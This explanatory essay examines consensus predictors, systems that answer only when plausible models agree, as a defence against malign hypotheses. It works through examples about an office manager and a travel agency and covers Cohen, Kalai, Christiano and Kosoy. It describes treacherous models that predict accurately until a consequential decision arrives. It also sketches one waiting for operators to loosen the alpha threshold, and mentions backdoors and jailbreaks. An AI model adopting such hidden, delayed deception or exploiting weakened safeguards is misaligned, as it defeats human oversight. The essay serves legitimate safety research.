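# Are predictors that act only on consensus useful on new tasks?

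## Predictors that act only on agreement, and the doubt about their use

A consensus predictor is a program that keeps many candidate models and answers only when the plausible ones agree. When they disagree, it abstains, and a person or another trusted source supplies the answer. The design comes from AI safety research and is meant to keep a predictor from acting on a forecast that one of its own models has deliberately got wrong. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) works out the mathematics for a program that learns to imitate a person.

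Most employers would want something similar from a human assistant. According to *Conservatism in Neocortex-like AGIs*, an assistant who feels torn about what to do should take only steps that are clearly good in every respect or, better, stop and ask. The worry is that the assistant would "freeze in place paralyzed forever" whenever every option looks bad, which is a poor strategy for a person and probably for a machine too.

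### Prior and posterior weight

Bayesian prediction starts from a list of hypotheses. Each is a candidate model of the thing to be predicted, such as a program that outputs probabilities for the next observation or action. Each has a prior weight, which is its probability before any data come in. After every observation, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior weights.

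Suppose a program is learning which payment requests an office manager approves. It has three hypotheses and watches her approve ten routine requests in a row.

| Hypothesis | Chance she approves a routine request | Chance she approves emptying the reserve account | Prior weight | Weight after 1 approval | Weight after 10 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
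| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Exception | 90% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

After the first approval, the unscaled weights are 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 for Strict, 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39 for Erratic and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for Exception. Dividing each by their total, 0.588, gives the fifth column. Ten approvals nearly eliminate Erratic, but they don't change the relative weights of Strict and Exception, because those two give every routine request the same probability. Strict began with ten times the weight of Exception and would keep that ratio after any number of routine requests.

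Suppose that Strict is the true hypothesis and a request arrives to empty the reserve account. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages the hypotheses by weight and puts the chance of approval at about 9.5%. A program that acted by sampling from that average would empty the account roughly one time in ten. This rate depends heavily on the prior. If the prior weights of Strict and Exception were swapped, the program would empty the account nine times in ten.

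### Why a prior might favour malign hypotheses

The best-known general-purpose prior is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. It covers every program that an idealized computer could run, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The probability of a string of data is the combined weight of all the programs that print it. The prior therefore favors short explanations, which is a formal version of Occam's razor, but a program's running time does not affect its weight. As a more practical example, Cohen and colleagues give a prior that uses the same weighting by length but includes only programs that run in linear time.

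*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) presents AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that this prior gives real weight to hostile programs. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the universe from its beginning and then pick out the person. The second may well be shorter, since the starting conditions of a universe can be simpler than a description of a room. A third could simulate a different universe with very simple laws, in which intelligent beings have evolved and run their own simulation of ours. Xu guesses that specifying a universe with such beings would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, whereas any important real decision comes with about a million bytes of information. If the beings care about what happens here, they have a reason to predict correctly, so that their program keeps its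 weight, until a decision arrives that they want to influence. The program needs no extra code for this strategy, because the beings work it out themselves.

A hypothesis of this kind is malign: it predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve some aim of its own.

Whether the argument succeeds is disputed. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved from scepticism to the view that it has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff's method has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore needs a long description to specify that its data come from a decision-maker's sensors rather than from the inside of a star, and the simulation story provides a shorter one. But the story also needs a simple universe where life evolves fairly early, has computing power to spare and cares about influencing other universes.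 Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

The same problem can arise in a less exotic way. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, raises the possibility that inserting a short string of code could turn any hypothesis into a treacherous variant. The Exception hypothesis in the office is such a variant. It copies the true hypothesis everywhere except in one describable situation, so it is longer only by the description of that situation. If such variants add little length, a preference for short programs gives little assurance against them.

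Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, proposed the consensus rule as protection against malign hypotheses from any source. In the discussion that followed, Cohen guessed that honest models are shorter than treacherous ones and described the work as a precaution in case that guess is wrong.

### Agreement as a defence

Under the rule, the program in the office consults every hypothesis that is still plausible. Strict and Exception disagree about the reserve account, so the program abstains and asks the manager. She refuses. Exception had given that refusal zero probability, so its weight falls to zero and it never influences the program again. The only effect of its one false prediction was to interrupt the manager.

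The program did not have to identify the malign hypothesis. Demski explains that if at least one of the hypotheses consulted is benign and always accurate, the malign ones can only agree with it or block the answer by disagreeing. This holds even if 99 of 100 hypotheses are malign. Adding more malign hypotheses may lead to more abstentions but not to a false answer.

In the version by Cohen and colleagues, the program imitates a person called the demonstrator. When it abstains, it asks the demonstrator, which is called a query. The program acts only when all the hypotheses in a top set agree. It can't require agreement among all conceivable hypotheses, because at least one will always predict something different. The top set contains the hypotheses whose posterior weight passes a threshold α, so a smaller α admits more hypotheses and causes more abstention.

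*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a related idea to systems that produce text or images. The method takes several separately built models, draws a candidate output from one at random, and tends to accept it only if enough of the others would have produced it with similar probability. It abstains after a set number of failed attempts. It almost never accepts an output that only one model would ever have produced. Kalai and colleagues accept that this discards good work, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malign one".

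All of this rests on two assumptions. The first is realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the predictor considers. The second is a trustworthy fallback, meaning that whatever happens when the predictor abstains, whether a human answer, a safe default or no action, does no harm itself. Both assumptions can be challenged, but the two objections that follow apply even if both hold. Each is a reason that a predictor could be perfectly safe under these assumptions and still not be worth having.

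### The usefulness objection

Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Consequential decisions are often unprecedented.
2. Plausible hypotheses disagree about unprecedented cases, since past data have not yet forced them to agree there.
3. A consensus predictor abstains where plausible hypotheses disagree.
4. Most of the value of a predictor lies in consequential decisions, and abstaining on them forfeits most of that value.

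It follows that a consensus predictor would be safe but of little use. Premise 3 restates the rule, so the argument depends on the other three premises.

The pessimistic case for premise 2 appears in a comment under Xu's essay, in reply to a reader who suggested building an AI that halts whenever it has conflicting motivations. The reply was that if the AI halts at every small conflict, it "will always pause", and that if the designers allow some margin for conflict, the malign hypotheses will win because they explain so much of the data that they astronomically outweigh the true one. This claim is stronger than premise 2 needs, and it depends on the disputed argument about simulated universes.

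Kalai and colleagues provide more practical evidence. They describe a crucial limitation of their method: even benign language models may overlap very little, which they attribute to accidents of training. This finding does not carry over directly to decisions, because they define overlap by the probability of an exact output. Two models can recommend the same course of action in different words while assigning almost no probability to each other's sentences. Low overlap between texts therefore overstates how much the models disagree about what to do.

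Premises 1 and 2 both lean on the word "unprecedented", which has at least three meanings.

- **A new input** is one that the predictor has not seen before. Nearly everything is new in this sense. A payment request for £48.17 from a particular employee on a particular Tuesday has probably never occurred, yet Strict and Exception agree about it completely.
- **An unfamiliar input** is unlike anything the predictor has seen, as the manager's first request in a foreign currency would be for a program that has only ever watched her deal in pounds. Past data may say little about such a case, and hypotheses with identical records can come apart.
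- **A new task** is something that nobody has done, such as designing the first vaccine against a disease.

A new task can consist largely of familiar steps, and a very old task such as driving can involve an input unlike any before it. In the usefulness objection, Premise 1 sounds most convincing about new tasks, because the decisions people would most like help with are often ones that nobody has faced. Premise 2 sounds most convincing about unfamiliar inputs. The conclusion follows only if the same decisions fit both premises, and showing that important tasks are new does not show that hypotheses will disagree about the steps in them. The conditions under which hypotheses agree are a subject for learning theory.

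Malign hypotheses complicate this, because they can disagree about inputs that look quite ordinary. An input need only meet the description of the exception.

Premise 4 raises the separate question of how to measure usefulness. One measure is the total number of times the predictor abstains over its lifetime, which matters to whoever has to answer the resulting queries. Cohen and colleagues prove a result of roughly this kind, showing that their imitator queries less often as it learns. Another measure is coverage, the share of inputs on which the predictor answers, with each input weighted by how much is at stake.

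The share of requests a predictor answers can differ greatly from the share of value it delivers. Xu suggests, as a conservative figure, that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough for simulators to care about. Suppose a predictor faces 100,000 requests, 100 of them are important, and each important one is worth as much as 1,000 routine ones. If it abstains on exactly those 100, it answers 99.9% of requests but delivers only about half of the available value. If each important request is worth 10,000 routine ones, it delivers about 9%.

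These figures are based on the worst case for where abstentions fall, and they count an abstention as having no value. But when the predictor abstains, the demonstrator usually answers the query. The user has to wait, the demonstrator has to spend time answering, and the answer may be worse than the one the predictor would have given. If the program only imitates its demonstrator, the two answers should be much the same. The loss is larger if people want the predictor because its answers are better than their own.

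### The competitiveness objection

A second objection is that competition may discourage the use of consensus predictors. A company that runs one has to keep staff on hand to answer queries, while a rival whose system always answers does not. If the predictor abstains often, or abstains on the decisions that earn the most, customers and investment will go to the rival. The predictor would then protect only the shrinking group that still used it.

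One critic made a version of this point in the discussion of Cohen's 2021 post. The critic argued that an imitator cannot do much better than its demonstrator, so if some other approach can produce superhuman systems, there will be "a massive incentive to ditch" imitation. The critic did not mention abstention, but frequent abstention would add to that incentive.

The cautious company could also keep the predictor and loosen its threshold by raising α, so that fewer hypotheses can block an answer. This would reduce abstentions at once, and it might cause no visible problems for a long time. But the true hypothesis may be the one that drops out of the top set, and without it nothing in the set would contradict the malign hypotheses. The same discussion sketches how a malign hypothesis might reason. It would keep predicting accurately and hope that "the operators quietly increase alpha after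 the billionth query".

In December 2025, a month after Kalai and colleagues described consensus sampling, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticised the method because it "relies on frequent abstention to avoid unsafe outputs, which reduces utility". The paper proposes an algorithm that never abstains. If no candidate has been accepted after a set number of rounds, it returns one of the rejected candidates. The original method would have abstained in these runs, and their share is (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the models overlap. The paper's safety proof relies on this share becoming tiny over many rounds, but with an overlap of 0.1 and ten rounds it is 35%. The paper comes from researchers and not from a firm that was losing customers, so it is weak evidence about markets, but it does show how readily engineers can come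 to treat abstention as a defect to remove.

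## How disagreement becomes abstention

Under Cohen and colleagues' rule, the program compares the probabilities its hypotheses give to each action, rather than checking whether the hypotheses recommend the same action. The further apart these probabilities are, the more likely the program is to abstain.

### The top set and the minimum rule

Suppose the program in the manager's office now has four hypotheses, H1 to H4, about whether she will approve an unusual expense claim. The program takes four steps.

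1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It works down the ranking and admits a hypothesis to the top set if its weight is at least α times the summed weight of the hypotheses ranked at or above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any admitted hypothesis gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, it queries the demonstrator.

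With α = 0.1, the calculation looks like this.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Summed weight down to this rank | Weight ÷ sum | In the top set? | Chance she approves | Chance she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| H2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| H3 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| H4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | No | not used | not used |

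The lowest probability of approval is 0.6, from H3, and the lowest probability of refusal is 0.1, from H1. The program therefore approves the claim with probability 0.6, refuses it with probability 0.1, and asks the manager with the remaining probability of 0.3.

All three admitted hypotheses favor approval here, but the program still abstains three times in ten. Cohen writes in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the program asks for help when plausible models "disagree about probabilities". A slightly unpredictable person can cause that kind of disagreement even when no hypothesis is malign.

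Now suppose H3 assigns approval a probability of zero. The lowest probability of approval drops to zero, the lowest probability of refusal stays at 0.1, and the program queries with probability 0.9. H3 has only 15% of the weight, but it can rule out an action completely. If the manager then approves the claim, H3's weight falls to zero and it can no longer rule out actions.

The minimum makes the program safe. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the program is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be, so it never does something she would never do.

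When the demonstrator is unpredictable, a malign hypothesis can do slightly more than interrupt her, because blocking one of her usual choices makes the others more common. Suppose H1 is true, so she refuses one such claim in ten. In the original example, the program refuses by itself with probability 0.1, and she refuses in a tenth of the queries, which adds 0.03 and raises refusals from 10% to 13%. When H3 blocks approval, refusals rise to 19%. Cohen and colleagues show that, at any step, the total probability of an action is at most (1 + the query probability) times its probability under the demonstrator. Both examples reach that limit exactly, at 1.3 and 1.9 times her refusal rate.

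The program updates its weights only when the demonstrator answers a query, because its own actions are not evidence about what she would do. So if the wrong hypotheses are in the top set, only another query can correct that.

### What α controls

The earlier office example shows what can go wrong when α is too large. After ten routine approvals, Strict, the true hypothesis, had a weight of 0.90, and Exception, which predicts that the manager will approve emptying the reserve account, had 0.09. If their prior weights had been swapped, Exception would have 0.90 and Strict 0.09. Strict's weight would then be 9.1% of the sum of its own weight and all higher-ranked weights, just short of the 10% that α = 0.1 requires. Exception would be alone in the top set, and the program would empty the account without asking anyone. With α = 0.05, Strict would join the top set, the two would disagree completely,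 and the program would query.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They accordingly recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w. In the reversed office example w is 0.02, so a guarantee of 99% would need α = 0.0002. (The guarantee is a worst case. As it happens, α = 0.05 would have been enough for that one request.)

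Choosing α therefore means estimating how much prior weight the truth has, which is difficult because the demonstrator's behavior is what the predictor has to learn. Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on the estimate and list it among the main weaknesses of their results. The choice also affects usefulness, because the top set can hold up to 1/α hypotheses, which is 10 for α = 0.1 and 5,000 for α = 0.0002. If a designer chooses a very small α for safety, disagreement from any one of a very large number of hypotheses may make the predictor abstain.

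### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a photogenic setting. She chooses partly at random because clients like variety. For each client and feature, the chance of a yes is one-third, two-thirds or one. There are therefore twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, which gives 531,441 hypotheses.

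A client quits once the record of recommendations is more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin-starred restaurant quits the first time the recommended restaurant has no star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the program made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit. Queries came to about 1.5% of all steps, but this rate is low partly because on more than half of the steps no client wanted anything and every hypothesis predicted that the demonstrator would do nothing. Queries came to roughly 4% of actual requests.

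At step 1,000 of one run, the leading hypothesis gave a probability of 0.222 to one combination of features for the second client, but the program's own probability of choosing it was 0.111. The lower figure came from a rival hypothesis that differed on how often the client wanted local specialties. The rival's weight was about one four-millionth of the leader's, and most people would have dismissed it long before, but α = 10⁻¹⁴ was cautious enough to keep it in consideration.

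A rough calculation explains the total number of queries. Suppose the true chance of a yes for some feature is one-third, and under a rival hypothesis it is two-thirds. Each no from the demonstrator halves the rival's weight relative to the truth, and each yes doubles it. Since noes are twice as common, the weight halves about once every three answers on average. Reducing it to 10⁻¹⁴ takes about 47 halvings, or 140 answers. One answer covers all four features, so three clients need about 420. The actual average was somewhat higher, as expected, because queries about a client continue until the program has settled the slowest feature.

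By this reasoning, α = 10⁻⁷ would have needed about half as many queries. Extra caution added relatively few queries here because every answer counted against many wrong hypotheses at once. The general bounds allow for much worse cases, in which each answer removes only one wrong hypothesis.

The toy problem shows that the program can take over gradually without upsetting anyone. It barely tests the usefulness objection, because nothing new happens once the program has learned the twelve numbers. The same three clients return thousands of times, their tastes never change, and no hypothesis is set to change its predictions when a particular request arrives.

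### From copyright to consensus sampling

Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, compares separately built models instead of using a ranked list of hypotheses, which language models and image generators lack. It extends an idea for preventing copyright infringement.

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) tried to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. Their method divides the data so that each protected work falls into only one part, then trains a model on each part. A model may memorize the works it has seen, but models trained on other parts could reproduce them only by accident. In one demonstration, they added many copies of two images to a standard set of small pictures. A model trained on everything reproduced both images, while each of two partial models reproduced only one. They then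 combined the partial models to favor outputs that both would produce. The method is meant to guarantee that the combined model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to copy a work as a model that had never seen it, where k is a number of bits.

Consensus sampling aims to avoid unsafe outputs rather than outputs that resemble a protected work. It doesn't require anyone to define unsafe outputs in advance or be able to recognize them. This matters for harms that may be impossible to detect by inspection, such as a hidden flaw in a program or a secret message inside a picture.

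The user chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. In each attempt, the method picks a model at random, draws an output from it and finds the probability each model gives to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects all R outputs, it abstains.

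Here are four possible outputs from three models, with s = 2.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Missing from one | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Uneven | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 43% |
| From one model only | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |

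The safety guarantee follows from this ratio. The chance of drawing an output in a given attempt is the average of the probabilities the models assign to it. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever ones they are. Summing over all unsafe outputs and allowing for R attempts shows that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the mean risk of the safest s models, however unsafe the others are.

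The bound on the risk is a multiple of the sound models' own risk, so it is useful only when that risk is small. If sound models would insert a hidden security flaw once in a billion outputs, ten attempts raise the bound to one in 100 million. If users can trick them into something harmful 5% of the time, ten attempts raise it to 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend the method for harms that a sound model would almost never cause. It works better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

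### Overlap and the number of attempts

The method abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give each output. Z depends on the overlap of the safe models. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any of them gives each output. It is one for identical models and zero for models that would never produce the same output. A system built from two models with zero overlap always abstains if it relies on only one of them being safe.

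The minimum rule uses the same quantity. The hypotheses about the expense claim had an overlap of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the program acted without asking with probability 0.7. Consensus sampling with s = 1 and R = 1 gives the same probabilities as the minimum rule applied to the top set. The two methods differ after an abstention, because consensus sampling has no demonstrator to ask and learns nothing from having abstained.

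A larger s makes a veto weaker. When H3 assigns approval zero probability and s = 1, the system abstains 90% of the time with one attempt and 59% of the time with five. With s = 2, those figures fall to 45% and about 2%. However, s = 2 requires two sound models instead of one. If H3 were the only sound model, the system would often approve the claim despite its veto.

Extra attempts also reduce abstention, but they can increase risk. Suppose two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2. Then Z is at least 0.1, and the chance of abstaining is at most 35% after 10 attempts and 1% after 44. Under the basic guarantee, the risk after 44 attempts could be as high as 44 times the safe models' average. But Kalai and colleagues also prove that, however many attempts there are, the multiple never exceeds 1/Z, which is at most 10 here. When models overlap well, further attempts therefore add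 little risk. The limit on attempts matters for prompts where the models barely overlap. If Z were one in a million, unlimited attempts would eventually produce an answer, but its risk could be as high as a million times the safe models' average.

A designer can also make the test more lenient by multiplying every acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of one. This makes abstention much rarer but raises the risk bound by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues defend the option by arguing that an attacker who doesn't know what the safe models would produce may be unable to exploit the leniency. This defense relies on the attacker's ignorance, much as raising α relies on the true hypothesis already having plenty of weight.

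### How often it abstains in experiments

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on image generation with 30 prompts and three sources, one of them unsafe. The system abstained 37% of the time with one attempt and never with four. It produced no unsafe images, whereas a plain mixture of the three sources produced them 33% of the time.

Thirty prompts is a small sample. If each prompt is an independent trial, the 95% intervals are 0.22 to 0.54 for the abstention rate of 0.37, 0.19 to 0.51 for the unsafe rate of 0.33, and 0 to 0.11 for a rate of zero. The improvement in safety is therefore too large to be explained by chance, but the true rate of unsafe images could still be several percent, far above the tiny risks for which the method makes most sense. The fall in abstention is about what the formula predicts. If Z were 0.63 for every prompt, four attempts would leave an abstention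 rate of 2%, or less than one prompt in 30.

Another set of experiments gave very different results. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, plain consensus sampling abstained in 72% to 83% of runs, most often when the unsafe models colluded. The researchers repeated their experiments 8,000 times, so chance doesn't explain the high rate, but the experiments were simulations. The researchers built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of small Qwen language models on tests of harmful requests, then distorted these to represent models under an attacker's control. They were also promoting a rival method, the variant that never abstains. Neither result is much of a guide to abstention in practice, because the rate depends heavily on how far the particular models overlap.

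### The lone genius and the long report

Kalai and colleagues regard the loss of a lone genius's work as unavoidable. Suppose one of three models designs a drug that the other two would never have come up with. The other two could be the safe ones, and both give the design zero probability. Any rule that limits risk to a multiple of the safe models' risk must therefore reject the drug, because any multiple of zero is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can abstain less often without raising the worst-case multiple.

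This is a problem for new tasks if one model is far more capable than the rest. It is less of a problem if several models are about equally capable, because each of them might produce the same solution even if it is new to the world.

Long outputs are a more ordinary difficulty. Vyas and colleagues found little overlap between language models on long texts, even when they had trained the models in the same way. Small differences can cause this. Two sound models writing the same report might differ only in their preference between two equally good wordings, with one model using the first wording 60% of the time and the other using it 40% of the time. Their overlap on one such choice is 80%. Over 100 independent choices it is about 4%, and over 400 it is about one in 20,000. Real models should overlap somewhat more than this, because a good language model, like a good writer, tends to stick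 to a convention once it has started with it.

The problem mostly goes away when answers are short and constrained. Kalai and colleagues point out that overlap and agreement are the same thing on a yes-or-no question, because each answer can be worded only one way. Chemical formulas and factual identifications may also overlap well. For longer work, the researchers suggest steering every model towards the output of one small, weak model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful. Large models could give the small one hints and then check its answer, which might let it write a proof it would be unlikely to find alone. The researchers offer this as a direction for research and have not shown that it works.

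## How many abstentions the theory allows

Unlike consensus sampling, Cohen and colleagues' imitator learns from its abstentions, so it should query less often over time. The theory gives some idea of how fast its queries should decline.

### The bound on queries

Let θ be the probability that the program queries at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the true hypothesis is among those considered,

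expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Here |A| is the number of available actions, α is the threshold for the top set, and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The sum runs over an unlimited number of steps, but the right-hand side is a fixed number, B.

Because the sum is finite, frequent querying eventually stops. Each step with a query probability of at least 0.1 adds at least 0.001 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 1,000 × B.

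The program may still keep querying forever, though less and less often, because the cubes of the query probabilities shrink much faster than the probabilities themselves. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time, but the expected number of queries would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. In general, the theorem limits the average query rate over the first t steps to the cube root of B/t. This limit is informative only once t exceeds B, and halving it then takes eight times as many steps.

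The cube appears because the program learns only when it asks, so it learns very little once it rarely asks. If it observed every decision the demonstrator made, a similar theorem would bound the sum of θ². It observes each decision only with probability θ, which adds the third factor of θ.

The bound depends heavily on w. Since α must be smaller than w, the factor α⁻³ is larger than 1/w³, and the bracket contributes another factor of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the bound as effectively quartic. If α shrinks in proportion to w, halving w makes B 16 times as large.

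The travel agency has 17 actions (16 combinations of restaurant features, plus doing nothing). If all 531,441 hypotheses start with equal weight, w is 3⁻¹². With α = 10⁻¹⁴, B is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The program actually made about 487 queries.

These numbers measure slightly different things, but the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability, so the sum of cubes in the experiment should have been at most about 487. A program that had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ steps, and the theorem would still allow it to have asked at every step.

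So the bound is extremely loose for this problem. Most of the excess comes from α. A less cautious α of 10⁻⁹ would still keep the true hypothesis in the top set with probability above 99.9%, but B would be 2 × 10³⁵. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate. They found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether a better bound exists.

The gap doesn't show that queries would be as few on other problems, where an answer may count against far fewer wrong hypotheses.

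Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a long run of queries and using the posterior weights at the end as a new prior. If half the weight is on hypotheses that confidently predict one action and half is on hypotheses that confidently predict another, a single answer nearly doubles the true hypothesis's weight. Ten such answers would multiply it by about 1,000 and cut a quartic bound by a factor of 10¹². This fails if the wrong hypotheses match the true one except that each departs from it at a different step, because each answer then removes only one of them.

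### Christiano's hard case

Paul Christiano described a case of this kind in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. Each hypothesis disagrees with all the others on exactly one decision. Here is the case for N = 4.

| Decision | True hypothesis | Bad 1 | Bad 2 | Bad 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
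| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

A "yes" on the fourth decision would be catastrophic. The predictor has no way to identify the true column, and at the start every decision has the same split, with one hypothesis against the rest. Always following the majority would produce only one mistake, but it would be the catastrophic one, so the predictor has to abstain and request the answer. In the order shown, each of the first three answers removes one bad hypothesis, leaving only the true one by the fourth decision.

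The worst order takes N − 1 queries. If the fourth decision came first, one answer would remove all three bad hypotheses. In a random order, the average is about N/2. When all the hypotheses start with equal weight, N is 1/w, so no bound on queries that depends only on w can grow more slowly than 1/w. Cohen accepted this and added that the proven bound was worse.

By contrast, the total error of an ordinary Bayesian average grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For the travel agency's prior, 1/w is 531,441 and its base-2 logarithm is about 19. If a model of a person took a trillion bits to describe, 1/w would be 2 to the power of a trillion and its logarithm would be a trillion. Christiano concluded that a useful bound would have to use some other feature of the hypotheses, such as how few of the plausible ones are treacherous.

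### Kosoy's margin rule

AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied with a rule that does this. It applies to yes-or-no predictions by hypotheses that are always certain of their answers, and the designer has to supply two numbers:

- **δ** is a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The predictor discards every hypothesis with less weight than this.
- **ε** is an upper bound on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses.

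At each step, the predictor takes the hypotheses that no answer has yet contradicted and adds up the prior weight for "yes" and for "no". It gives the answer with more weight if the difference is greater than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other answer. Otherwise it queries.

Suppose malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε = 0.05, and the weights are 0.50 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no". Even if every malign hypothesis supported "yes", removing them would leave at least 0.45, so "yes" would still win. If the weights were 0.32 and 0.30, malign hypotheses could have decided the result, so the predictor would ask.

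This is more permissive than the consensus rule. In the first example, the predictor answers even though hypotheses with a total weight of 0.30 disagree, and the true hypothesis could be one of them. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, meaning that its mistakes do no serious harm. She found this plausible but wanted a formal justification.

While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the predictor queries only when the two sides have almost equal weight, so either answer removes about half of the surviving weight. After roughly log₂(1/ε) queries, the surviving weight is about ε. From then on, a query may remove only one hypothesis, but each hypothesis has weight at least δ, so at most about ε/δ of them remain. The total number of queries is therefore of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

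Suppose ε is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and δ is 2⁻²³, so ε/δ is 8. The first phase takes about 20 queries and the second about 8, or perhaps twice that with constants included. For the same w and two actions, with α a hundredth of w, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives about 2 × 10³⁵ queries. But unlike Kosoy's rule, their theorem covers people who act partly at random.

Now suppose δ is 2⁻¹²⁰, so that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰. The first phase still takes about 20 queries, but the second could take 10³⁰. No predictor will ever make that many decisions, so the bound would allow a query on every one.

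If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, the ratio depends on how many more bits the true hypothesis takes to describe than the malign ones. The table assumes one person answers one query a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Extra bits | ε/δ | Time to answer the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 2 days |
| 20 | about 1 million | 9 years |
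| 30 | about 1 billion | 9,000 years |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10²⁵ years |

Christiano agreed that Kosoy had settled the number of queries for people whose choices are fully predictable. For other people, Christiano expected a bound that grows with the square of the ratio, because a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one clear false prediction. Squaring would turn a ratio of 8 into a factor of 64, and 2¹⁰⁰ into 2²⁰⁰. Kosoy thought extending the result to these people was mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, because probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as in the 1/√t example.

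### The dispute over the ratio

Christiano thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If good models are a trillion bits long, a ratio that large requires the shortest honest and treacherous models to differ in length by only one part in ten billion. Christiano would have been surprised if their lengths were much closer than that.

Cohen pointed out that a single malign hypothesis causes only one query, however much weight it has. The ratio leads to many queries only if the weight is spread over many hypotheses that err on different occasions. Christiano answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models shorter than the honest one, since anyone could pad the first with extra bits. But the padding would add queries only if it changed the occasions on which the model errs, because one answer would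 eliminate all identical copies.

Cohen was more hopeful, partly because the phase when each answer halves the surviving weight might last a long time. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, Cohen expected at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. Cohen wasn't convinced that this phase would ever end. If it did, the remaining rivals would all be able to predict well, and the truth's share of the weight would no longer be tiny. That share would depend on the ratio of honest to treacherous models, and Cohen considered an overhead proportional to that ratio acceptable.

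Christiano replied that the phase must end if there are any competent treacherous models, because they make mistakes too rarely for ordinary observations to expose them. Christiano added that if safety in practice depends on a long first phase, someone should prove a theorem about it.

Cohen also expected many malign hypotheses to choose the same important moments, so one query could remove several of them. Christiano countered that a competent malign hypothesis would avoid any moment when it was nearly certain to be discovered.

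Their deepest disagreement was about which kind of model is shorter. Cohen guessed that honest models are shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. The part that computes the truth could serve as a model by itself, and Cohen argued that it must be simpler than the whole.

Christiano replied that a subroutine can be longer than the program that contains it. A short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. For example, a few lines of code can compute a million digits of pi and use them as a lookup table, which would take far more space to write out than the code. Similarly, a treacherous model might contain a compact method for deriving a model of a person, while the honest model might have to spell out that model in full.

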